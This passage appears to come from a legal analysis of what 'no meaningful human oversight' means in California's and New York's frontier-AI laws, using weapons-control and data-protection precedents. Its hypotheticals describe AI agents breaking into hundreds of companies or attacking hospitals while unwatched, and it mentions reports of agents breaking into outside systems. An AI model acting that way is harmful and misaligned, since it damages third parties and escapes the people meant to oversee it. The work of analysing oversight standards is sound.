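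The usual reply is that law is full of such words. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court upheld a local ordinance on items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court said business regulation faces a less strict test, because companies can study the rules in advance and ask for clarification, and that courts tolerate more vagueness where the penalties are civil. Both points apply here. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), California put the clause in its Business and Professions Code and Labor Code, and only companies with revenues above $500 million, which can afford lawyers, can face civil penalties for failing to report. In New York, *People v. Stuart* (2003) is an even closer parallel. The Court of Appeals upheld a stalking law with criminal penalties that relied on the undefined phrase "no legitimate purpose", because ordinary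 people could understand it.

The objection is stronger when aimed at the forward-looking duties. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a sentencing provision on crimes that present "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The Court accepted applying a loose standard to what a defendant actually did, but objected to making judges apply it to an imagined typical version of the crime. A developer assessing catastrophic risk also has to imagine an incident and decide whether the human in it was paying enough attention. But the acts leave the developer to set its own thresholds and describe its own methods, and they excuse reasonable statements made in good faith, so a wrong guess about the imagined human rarely exposes the developer to a penalty.

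A challenger has the best chance with an argument based on free speech. *Flipside* calls for a stricter test when a vague law interferes with free expression, and these acts mostly require developers to publish information. A developer could argue that it does not know which risks it must write about, or which statements about them might mislead. That argument would be stronger in a disputed case, such as the engineer who reads every twentieth action, than as an attack on the whole clause. *Flipside* also holds that someone whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot complain that it is vague for others, and the clause on any reading covers an agent that a company leaves running unwatched for a weekend with nobody able to stop it.

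## Autonomous weapons and "meaningful human control"

Diplomats, soldiers and campaigners have argued since 2013 about how much a person must contribute before a machine may kill. Most of them have framed the argument around "meaningful human control", the standard proposed for human authority over weapons that select and attack targets. Their conclusions would not bind a judge reading the oversight clause, but few people have worked longer on what "meaningful" adds to "human". They began with a problem the clause also raises, which is that a person can be present, and even press the button, without contributing anything.

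### Article 36's proposal

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British organization that campaigns against harmful weapons. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence wrote in a doctrine note that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be a small technical step and could be entirely legal. In 2013 the UK government told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that the note cast doubt on this promise. Somebody always sets some of the parameters of a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" without a qualifier such as "meaningful" rules out almost nothing.

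The organization therefore called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and listed three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why an object has come up as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

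*Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for diplomats by Article 36, described two cases that fall short of meaningful human control. One is a weapon that roams freely and kills people without reporting to anyone, which no state was likely to defend. The other is a weapon whose operator presses a fire button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. The operator is "in the loop", the engineering term for a human step in an automated process, because he must press the button for each shot, but he decides nothing. A rule against weapons with "no human control" would prohibit the first weapon and arguably permit the second.

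The same memorandum gives an example of control without constant watching. Sensor-fused munitions, such as the German SMArt 155, search an area for a heat signature like a tank engine's and strike the first match. After launch the commander cannot choose what they hit, and a tractor or a school bus may match. But he sets where the search area lies, how large it is and how long the weapon searches. Article 36 reasoned that if the area is small and the time short, he can be expected to know what else is there and judge the risk. The operator of an AI agent can set similar limits, such as a fixed list of systems and one hour to work. An agent with an open-ended list and a week to run is closer to a weapon that roams freely.

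Article 36 (2016) later explained why it preferred "meaningful" to other adjectives. It thought "appropriate" was too tied to context and "effective" and "sufficient" were too tied to outcomes, while "meaningful" implied more than an administrative step. It conceded that any of these words is vague until somebody defines the control that states must keep, and said it had always offered the phrase as a way to structure a debate. A judge looking for a definition from Article 36, which invented the phrase, will find factors to weigh but no threshold.

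### What makes control meaningful

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, tried to fill the gap by looking at weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. They wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and concluded that control is meaningful when three things are true:

- operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon;
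- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful;
- the designers have tested the weapon, and the operators have had the training, to keep it under effective control.

Their method led them to reject stricter tests. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of such weapons, had asked for a commander with full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a quick way to call off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that people have fought without perfect awareness since at least the catapult, and that a rock can't be called back once thrown. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide and only sensor data to go on, but she is still in control because she understands the missile and judges whether to use it. At least 30 countries have defensive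 systems that shoot down incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. People set the rules, switch the system on and watch it so that they can switch it off.

If a court took the same approach to the oversight clause, an engineer could meaningfully supervise an agent without approving each command, provided she understood what it was doing and knowingly let it continue. A clerk who approves 400 actions an hour without reading them would not meet the first element. The account gives militaries more latitude than Article 36's does, and a developer would find it the most useful of the four discussed here. It is also tentative, since CNAS (2015) told the UN talks that it was describing how people control existing weapons, and took no position on whether states should adopt the concept.

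Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, were more demanding about where in a chain of command control must lie. They set conditions for before, during and after an attack. Before an attack, designers must make the technology predictable, reliable and transparent, and provide guidance on where commanders may use it. During the attack, a commander needs accurate information about the outcome she wants, the weapon and the surroundings. She must act while that information is current, and there must be some means of timely intervention. Afterwards, identifiable people must answer for what they did or failed to do. The conditions work together, so good engineering cannot make up for a commander who lacks the information she needs.

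They argue that a senior officer's general orders cannot satisfy the standard. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires precautions from "those who plan or decide upon an attack". From this they infer that a human must exercise legal judgment over each attack, and that a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. Without this rule, they fear, armies with autonomous weapons will stretch the word "attack" until a single decision covers a whole campaign. They admit that the law does not define where one attack ends and another begins.

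The word "conduct" in the state laws raises the same problem for the agent that breaks into 300 companies over a weekend. If each break-in is separate conduct, an operator who approved the campaign on Friday has given what Roff and Moyes would call a strategic order, and nobody has judged the individual attacks. His approval looks much more like oversight if the whole weekend is one piece of conduct. Roff and Moyes's reasoning supports treating each break-in separately, but it depends on a treaty provision that neither act contains an equivalent of. A court also cannot adopt their conditions unchanged, because they would allow timely intervention by "another system, process, or human", and only human intervention counts under the clause.

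A later essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law defends this account by describing human control as all the structures people create to manage war, and calls "the loop" an unhelpful idea. Under that view, a frontier model developer could count its testing, usage policies and safety committee as human oversight. The words "engaging in conduct" weigh against that reading.

Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, sees the vagueness as partly an advantage. One state might require informed approval of each action, another might accept a person with a veto, and a third might consider the original programming sufficient control. All three can sign the same text and work out its meaning through practice. International law already contains rules of this kind, such as the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. That ban settles the extreme cases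 and leaves states to argue in good faith about the rest.

Crootof's "floor" consists of the existing duties to distinguish military from civilian targets, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, although the title might suggest a minimum amount of human attention. She would reject any definition of meaningful control that puts soldiers or civilians at greater risk to keep a person involved. For example, a precision-guided munition may be safer for both sides than a piloted bomber, but a strict definition of control could lead a commander to choose the bomber.

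She also describes the two extremes of human control. A trained, informed person who monitors and approves every action is plainly in control, while an untrained person who pushes a button at every red light is "merely a human rubber stamp" and probably a scapegoat. Her examples of the wide grey area between them include cyber operations, which move too fast for a person to approve each step. This is a reason not to read the state clause too strictly. If a court required approval of each step, it would find almost every fast cyberattack unsupervised, including one that a team had planned in detail and followed on screen.

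*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most abstract account, which comes from moral philosophy. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, in which, roughly, people control their actions when those actions come from their own capacity to recognize and respond to reasons. The paper extends this theory to actions people carry out through machines, and proposes two necessary conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, it must always be possible to trace an outcome to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

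They explain that being in the loop is not enough, because a person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally. She may also lack information or options, be unable to react properly in the circumstances, or misjudge what the system can do. A court could question a witness about each of these problems.

The two conditions fit the clause badly. An agent could in principle satisfy both while running unattended, because neither requires anyone to watch it. The tracing condition is also too broad. If a criminal tells an agent to extort money from banks and goes on holiday, investigators can easily trace the extortion to him, but being to blame for starting a crime is different from supervising it.

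### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States has resisted the word "meaningful". Its Department of Defense had already adopted a different standard in Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and kept it when it reissued the directive in January 2023. The directive requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz and Scharre list the measures in the 2012 text that support this, including realistic testing against adaptive adversaries, limits on operating time, protection from tampering, training, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires senior officials to review many of them.

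The US delegation defended this wording in a 2018 working paper for the UN talks. It argued that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon and every kind of warfare, and that "appropriate" allows for the differences. It also distinguished judgment from control. An operator might control every function of a weapon yet exercise almost no judgment, if he reflexively approves every strike it recommends. Conversely, a munition that steers itself to the target a commander chose may carry out her judgment better than one aimed by hand.

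Critics can answer that "appropriate" has no lower limit, since a military could decide that the appropriate level is close to zero in some settings. Still, both camps use a person who presses a button by reflex as their example of failure. That agreement is more useful to a court than either adjective, because the two camps disagree about nearly everything else.

Britain's defense AI strategy uses a similar formula. According to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, a response from British campaigners, the government accepts that it would be wrong for weapons to select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The campaigners welcomed the acknowledgement of a limit but complained that the policy lacks detail.

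California and New York wrote "meaningful" rather than "appropriate", and the choice affects which incidents count. If the clause covered conduct with "no appropriate human oversight", an attack would qualify whenever the supervision was too weak for the risk. One tired operator watching 500 agents might provide real oversight that is still inappropriate. Under the enacted wording, the state has to show that such oversight was not meaningful at all, which is harder. But a developer cannot argue that a task was so routine that no supervision was appropriate, because "meaningful" oversight requires at least some supervision.

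The directive is also one of the few official texts that define a supervised machine. In the 2012 version, a human-supervised autonomous weapon is one designed so that operators can intervene and end its attacks "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In a dispute over the clause, a developer could cite this definition to argue that supervision does not require approval of each act. The state could respond that the definition requires a supervisor to be able to stop the machine in time, which someone who only reviews the logs afterward cannot do.

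### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2019 they agreed on guiding principles, one of which is that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of lethal force. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, consensus stops there, and even supporters of meaningful human control disagree about its content. They also sometimes disagree about what humans must control. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people were repeating the phrase without Article 36's final words, "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether humans had to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack.

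The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (Anews, 2026) reports that states instead gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding text was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

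About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report, says that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections, and that negotiators argued through the last night over a few words. Some observers now think states should prepare to move the talks outside the UN framework.

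The experts' working draft has moved away from Article 36's term "meaningful". Its 2025 versions used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term "judgement" with the campaigners' term "control" and adds the British qualifier "context-appropriate". They described the weapons as systems that can select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. The review conference agreed on a process but not a definition, so an American judge looking for an internationally accepted meaning of "meaningful" would not find one, and probably won't before 2028.

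### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known test of these ideas is Lavender, a system that does not itself fire weapons. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the Israeli military had used this AI-based program in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers, whom he did not name, told him Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the early weeks of the war. According to the report, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found the system right about 90 percent of the time, and then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying data. Officers mainly checked that the target was a man, and one said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval.

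The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement that the Guardian published. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and that the program is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own directives.

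The two versions conflict over what the tool does and what the analysts did with it. A directive that requires independent examination is some evidence that the examination happened, but it does not disprove an officer's statement that he skipped it in practice. His account is anonymous and may not describe every unit. If it is accurate, one officer spending 20 seconds on each name could have gone through all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

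Twenty seconds is sometimes enough. Horowitz and Scharre's fighter pilot may have less, but she is deciding whether to fire on one aircraft, with training and knowledge of the situation around her. The officer in Abraham's report checked a person's sex, which is very weak evidence of whether that person is a combatant. Crootof draws on her earlier definition of an "effectively autonomous" weapon as one whose operator lacks time to evaluate the target, its military significance and the likely incidental harm. Twenty seconds was almost certainly too short for the officer to make that evaluation. The check would also fail Article 36's requirement of information and the American requirement of judgment, even though a person approved every name.

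A defender of the practice would argue that someone more senior made an informed, conscious decision by ordering the sample, reading the result and accepting an error rate of one in ten. Roff and Moyes would answer that a decision about the whole list is not a judgment about any individual attack. The pilot who later dropped the bomb does not supply that judgment either. Horowitz and Scharre allow a pilot to rely on people who chose the target earlier, but that only works if one of them actually chose it.

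Neither state law would apply to Lavender, because it belongs to a foreign army and nobody has shown that it is a frontier model. But a company could easily organize its work in the same way. Suppose it samples 300 of an AI agent's actions, finds 270 acceptable, and tells its staff to quickly approve the agent's other actions. Reviewing the sample is human oversight of the model's general performance, but if the agent then attacks a hospital, no one will have exercised any judgment about that attack.

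### What carries over to the state laws

Some of the vocabulary of the autonomous weapons debate closely matches that of the AI laws. Human Rights Watch (2013) warned of weapons that could fire on targets "without meaningful human intervention", nearly the same phrase as in New York's first RAISE Act. In an endnote to its 2013 memorandum, Article 36 imagined a computer directing a distant strike "without human intervention or supervision", which uses two of the three nouns in the final clause's "oversight, intervention, or supervision".

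These parallels in ideas and vocabulary do not prove that the drafters borrowed from the weapons debate. The words are common, and the bills do not show where the phrase came from. The term "meaningful human control" had also spread well beyond weapons by the time the bills were drafted. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes it as used in many other contexts. A lawyer can cite the weapons literature, like a dictionary, to show how informed people use "meaningful", but not as evidence of what the legislatures intended.

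The text is also a reason for caution, because the evasion clause refers to "control" and the oversight clause does not. Courts would presume that difference to be deliberate. Control suggests the power to determine what happens, and a person can oversee or supervise something with less power.

Within those limits, courts can draw some useful factors from the weapons debate. The factor with the broadest support is information, because every account of meaningful control excludes a person who doesn't know what she is approving. The information can come from a machine, as it does for the pilot, if the person knows how that machine tends to fail. An employee who reads only the agent's own summary of its plan is in a weaker position, especially if she has no way to notice errors in the summary.

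How much time a person needs for review depends on the decision. A minute may be plenty for approving one command to delete a file but far too short for approving a 40-page attack plan. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, suggest that people with enough time may still not use it.

Authority means being able to stop or change what the machine does in time to affect the outcome. Accounts of meaningful human control disagree about whether a commander must be able to call off an attack after launch, but a cyberattack that runs for days is more like a long patrol than a missile in flight, because there is time to intervene. An operator who launches one with no means of stopping it has chosen to give up that authority, since the technology would have allowed it.

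Accountability is harder to transfer from the weapons debate to the state laws. Horowitz and Scharre worry about cases like one in 2003, when the American Patriot air-defense system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots, although no human had picked the aircraft as targets. The weapons accounts therefore treat having a responsible person as part of control. Under the state laws, accountability is better treated as evidence of oversight. If a company had assigned someone to watch the agent and explain any failure, that person was more likely to be watching. But if no one was overseeing the agent during the attack, blaming an employee afterwards does not change that.

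The two rules differ most in structure. States must maintain meaningful human control, and under most accounts a weapon falls short if any one condition is missing. The oversight clause applies only when meaningful involvement is absent, so any one meaningful form of it is probably enough to avoid the clause. Many cases therefore fail the weapons standard without coming under the clause. For example, an operator who knows every target, follows the attack on screen and can stop it at any moment does not satisfy Horowitz and Scharre's third element if she has had no training, but a court would almost certainly not find that the system acted with no meaningful human oversight.

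## Automated decisions in European and British data law

Like the oversight clause, some rules in European and British data protection law apply only when real human involvement is missing. Lenders and employers avoid those rules if their staff take a real part in decisions, which gives them a reason to claim that staff do. Regulators and courts have had to test such claims, and no other body of law has gone further in separating real from nominal involvement.

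### Article 22 and the token gesture

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces legal limits on automated decisions to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from assessing a person's behavior solely by automated processing. A 1995 EU directive turned the idea into a general right. The current rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

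A company may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person has given explicit consent. If the company relies on contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The text of Article 22 does not require human involvement to be "meaningful", but EU regulators have interpreted it that way. In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, then the group of EU data protection authorities, issued guidelines that require more than a token gesture, from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them in 2018. Under the guidelines, a company cannot escape Article 22 by having an employee routinely apply whatever the software recommends, even though, on a literal reading,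 a single click by an employee would mean that the decision no longer rested "solely" on a machine.

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took the same view. In 2019 the ICO summarized both sets of guidance and added that reviewers must weigh up and interpret a recommendation, using all the available data and other relevant factors. The regulators thus required meaningful involvement even though the text they were interpreting does not use the word "meaningful". A judge applying the oversight clause has an easier task, because the legislatures included the word.

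### Uber, Ola and the symbolic reviewer

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers after its software flagged signs of fraud. It argued that the software only raised a suspicion, which a specialist risk team in Kraków then investigated, and that two members of the team had to agree before a driver lost his account. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

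The appeal court found that the human involvement was little more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had not shown that its employees had any real influence on the result, and the drivers had no chance to give their side before losing their accounts. The decisions therefore counted as solely automated, even though Uber had a team, a procedure and a rule requiring two signatures. By the same reasoning, requiring a second person to approve each risky action of an AI agent does not help a company if neither approver examines the action.

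The Ola judgment dealt with a simpler arrangement. When Ola's software classified a trip as invalid, it deducted money from the driver's pay, and no employee took part before the deduction. The court treated these deductions as solely automated too.

Uber's practices led to a second dispute in August 2026, when the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined it almost €825 million. The authority found that Uber's systems had deactivated drivers between 2018 and 2022 over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, with no human involved in the decision (IO+, *Uber fined €825M*, 2026). Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and calls the fine disproportionate. It says it deactivated only 126 drivers across Europe over low ratings in 2021 (Newsbeast, *Πρόστιμο 825 εκατ. ευρώ στην Uber για αυτοματοποιημένες διακοπές συνεργασίας με οδηγούς*). A spokesperson told Reuters that its policies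 include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The company has appealed.

If the authority is right about the facts, this is an easy case and reveals little about how much human involvement is enough. The 2023 judgment is more useful on that question because people did take part. The authority also addressed the question in draft guidance of March 2025, under which reviewers need real power to overrule the system (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

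### SCHUFA and the score that decides

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, took a different approach to the problem in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision because the bank chose whether to lend.

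The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have owed the applicant no explanation because it had not taken a decision, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated. The German court that referred the case had observed that a poor score leads to refusal almost every time.

The Court of Justice's test is stricter than the one about token gestures. It looks at how much the machine's output determined the result, and a loan officer with authority, training and plenty of time may still follow the score in nearly every case. The Amsterdam court instead examined what the reviewers contributed.

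Suppose an AI agent ranks 50 hospital networks by how easy they are to attack, and its operator always chooses the top ten. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the ranking is the decision and the operator merely carries it out. A state attorney general could use that argument against a developer who cites the operator's choice as oversight. But SCHUFA depended on the meaning of "decision", a word that is not in the oversight clause. Its test, whether a person "draws strongly" on the automated output, would also be too broad, because it would cover an operator who studies a good plan carefully and agrees with it. A high rate of agreement is better treated as a reason to ask what the operator examined.

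### Britain's "no meaningful human involvement"

Britain has since put the regulators' reading into legislation. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. No known statute comes closer to the American wording. Both texts use "no meaningful human" before a noun such as "involvement" or "oversight", and neither defines "meaningful". The British rule has been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

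The Act also relaxed the restrictions on automated decisions. The ICO describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Companies may now fully automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

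Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which here means automated evaluation of a person from her data. A minister may also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations listing cases in which there is or is not meaningful involvement. New York's DIGIT could use its rulemaking power in much the same way.

Section 80 contains a looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who could have rejected a result but never looked at it had that opportunity, whereas the general rule would require her to take part in the decision. Parliament therefore distinguished the chance to act from actual involvement.

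That distinction helps with the engineer who can stop an AI agent but ignores it all night. Her opportunity to intervene would satisfy the intelligence services test, but she is hardly involved. California and New York listed oversight, intervention and supervision, which are all things people do, and they could have written "opportunity" if they meant that. A developer might answer that a night watchman supervises a building even when nothing happens, but that is true only if he is paying attention.

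The rules for police and other law enforcement bodies deal directly with after-the-fact review. These bodies must normally offer the same safeguards as companies, but they may withhold them for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This review makes up for the missing safeguards, but the original decision still counts as solely automated.

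Both the GDPR and the British Act use "human intervention" for a remedy that a person can demand after a machine has made a decision. A developer could cite this to argue that "intervention" in the oversight clause includes reviewing logs after the system has acted, but the argument is weak because data law grants the remedy on the basis that the decision was solely automated.

### The ICO's criteria and examples

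The most detailed account of the British test is ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). ICO published the draft on 31 March 2026 and closed the consultation on 29 May (ICO, 2026). Final guidance was due in the summer, but ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

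Under the draft, a person who is meaningfully involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision rests.

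The list is not exhaustive, and the ICO expects the person to apply it to every decision about an individual. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The person must also be involved before the organization applies the decision, while they can still change the result. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because designers finish their work long before anyone's case comes up. The ICO also advises organizations to record how the person took part.

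The draft and a related ICO report on recruitment give examples on both sides of the line.

| Situation | Human part | Meaningful? |
|---|---|---|
| A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late | An HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning | Yes |
| A tool ranks job candidates | A recruiter weighs every score, profile and set of answers, and has access to CVs, before deciding | Yes |
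| A tool rates candidates red, amber or green | A manager glances at the red ones and rejects them | No, for the red candidates |
| A bank's system sets a customer's credit limit | Staff look at the case only if the customer complains | No |
| An algorithm sets a factory worker's pay for each shift | Nobody reviews or adjusts the rate | No |

The HR manager's role is fairly modest. She reviews a simple record of late arrivals and decides for herself what should follow. The ICO does not require her to disagree with the system occasionally or to spend a fixed time on each case. Reviewing is harder when the output is a complex profile, which the ICO warns reviewers may struggle to explain or challenge.

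In its recruitment report, *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO asks whether a person can really influence a decision before it takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it, or merely applies the system's result. Most of the employers it spoke to thought their tools only supported decisions made by people. The evidence suggested otherwise, because managers with many applications to handle were unlikely to look at candidates with low scores. The employers had described the process as they had designed it, but their managers worked differently, and the ICO didn't accuse any employer of inventing its reviewers.

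The manager in the red, amber and green example has been trained to review every score, has the same authority over all the candidates, and sees the same kind of information about each. Using the same tool on the same day, she is meaningfully involved in choosing among the green candidates but not in rejecting the red ones. The example supports dividing up the weekend attack on 300 companies in the same way, so that the operator's decision to spare a dozen hospitals would not count as involvement in the break-ins at the other companies.

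The ICO also distinguishes applying a rule from making a judgment. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards it accepts, the software that rejects a card only carries out the shop's decision. A criminal who writes a program to lock every computer on a fixed list has also made the decision himself. But an AI agent that chooses whom to attack and how does much more than apply a rule, even if the criminal gave it the goal.

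### AI agents and the EU AI Act

The ICO has begun to apply these ideas to AI agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that on 8 October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence that set out its current expectations. Organizations must assess the whole workflow, because a series of small machine decisions can together have a significant effect on someone. Human input at one point is not necessarily meaningful involvement. The ICO also wants people involved at critical moments, and suggests keeping logs so that an organization can reconstruct what an agent did.

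One agent might collect evidence about a benefit claim, a clerk might confirm the claimant's identity, and a second agent might refuse the claim. The clerk does real work, but she has no part in the refusal. A developer who points to a human in an agent's workflow has the same problem if that person never dealt with the part that caused the harm.

The ICO plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027, according to *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026). In October, it announced that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent testing and deployment of agents, including reports that some had broken into outside systems.

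Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, resisting automation bias, overriding their output and stopping them. These duties will apply to uses such as recruitment from 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*. Even if a developer had designed its system to meet such a standard, a court applying the oversight clause would still have to ask whether anyone actually oversaw it.

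### Which factors transfer

European and British data law gives an individual rights against an organization that makes a decision about her without real human involvement. Under the California and New York acts, a finding that no human was really involved affects only what a developer must plan for and report.

This difference matters most for the ICO's rule that a person must consider every decision. Each rejected job candidate has her own claim to the manager's attention, however carefully the manager read other candidates' answers. A cyberattack may consist of thousands of small acts, such as scanning a port or trying a password, and nobody has a right to have the attacker think about each one. If an agent issues 10,000 commands over a weekend, a person would need about 167 hours to spend one minute on each. A court would do better to ask about the choices that shaped the harm, such as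 which organizations to attack and whether to destroy their data.

The ICO's objection to spot checks also applies here, but less strongly. The value of a sample depends on whether the reviewer can use it to correct what happens next. An engineer who reads every twentieth action of an AI agent may be supervising the whole task, because those actions show her how the rest is going, but a manager who reads every twentieth job application learns almost nothing about the other nineteen candidates.

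Authority, real consideration and timing transfer well because they concern how a person affects an outcome, not why the law protects someone. A person who lacks the power to change a result, approves it without looking, or looks only after the harm is done cannot influence it, whether the result is a refused loan or a stolen database. Competence transfers in part, because an operator who can't understand an agent's plan can't judge it. But a skilled criminal may understand the plan well without formal training.

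Data law cannot settle whose oversight counts. Its rules are written for reviewers who work for, or on behalf of, the organization responsible for the decision, and for organizations with lawful business. The oversight clause also has to be applied to cases where criminals direct a model for their own ends, which the ICO's examples do not include.

The two systems also differ on the burden of proof. Under the GDPR and its British version, an organization must be able to show that it complies, and Uber lost in Amsterdam partly because it could not show what its reviewers had contributed. An attorney general who sues a developer for failing to report an incident would normally have to prove that meaningful oversight was absent. A company with poor records could therefore lose in Europe and win in California on the same facts.

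A state's lawyers could draw another argument from the British text. The ICO interprets a phrase built almost the same way as the oversight clause, and concludes that a reviewer who lacks authority or ignores the relevant data provides "no meaningful" involvement. On that reading, even an hour of review can fail to be meaningful if the reviewer had no power to act on it, so "no meaningful" does not mean "almost none". The developer can reply that the criteria are advice to careful organizations, phrased as what a person "should" do, and that a court need not treat each of them as a condition. That reply is fair for training and record-keeping but less convincing for authority, since it is hard to see what a powerless reviewer adds.

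### The weight of foreign guidance in a state court

European judgments and British guidance would not bind a judge in California or New York, but the judge could still consider them. California's Evidence Code and New York's civil practice rules both allow courts to take judicial notice of foreign law, so a party could put the British Act before a judge without much difficulty. It is less clear how much the Act would persuade the judge.

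The British wording would carry more weight if the American drafters had copied it. In *Carolene Products v. United States* (1944), the US Supreme Court described a general rule that a legislature adopting another jurisdiction's wording also adopts earlier judicial interpretations of it. Nothing in the legislative record suggests that the drafters copied the British Act, although they could have, since it became law on 19 June 2025, about three months before SB 53 received its final wording. The phrase also has closer American predecessors in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act. Moreover, the rule concerns court interpretations that existed when the wording was adopted. The ICO is a regulator, and its draft came six months after California enacted SB 53 and four days after Governor Hochul signed New York's amended act.

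The guidance is also weak authority because it is not binding even in Britain, and the ICO has yet to finalize it. A statutory code of practice will follow, which British courts must take into account, but it is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice*. American courts do not automatically defer even to their own agencies. The California Supreme Court held in *Yamaha v. State Board of Equalization* (1998) that the weight of an agency's interpretation depends on the circumstances, including the agency's expertise and the care behind its reasoning. In *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance* (1980), the New York Court of Appeals saw little reason to rely on an agency when the question is purely how to read a statute. Because the ICO is a foreign regulator interpreting a different law, its guidance would carry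 weight in these courts only if they found its reasoning persuasive.

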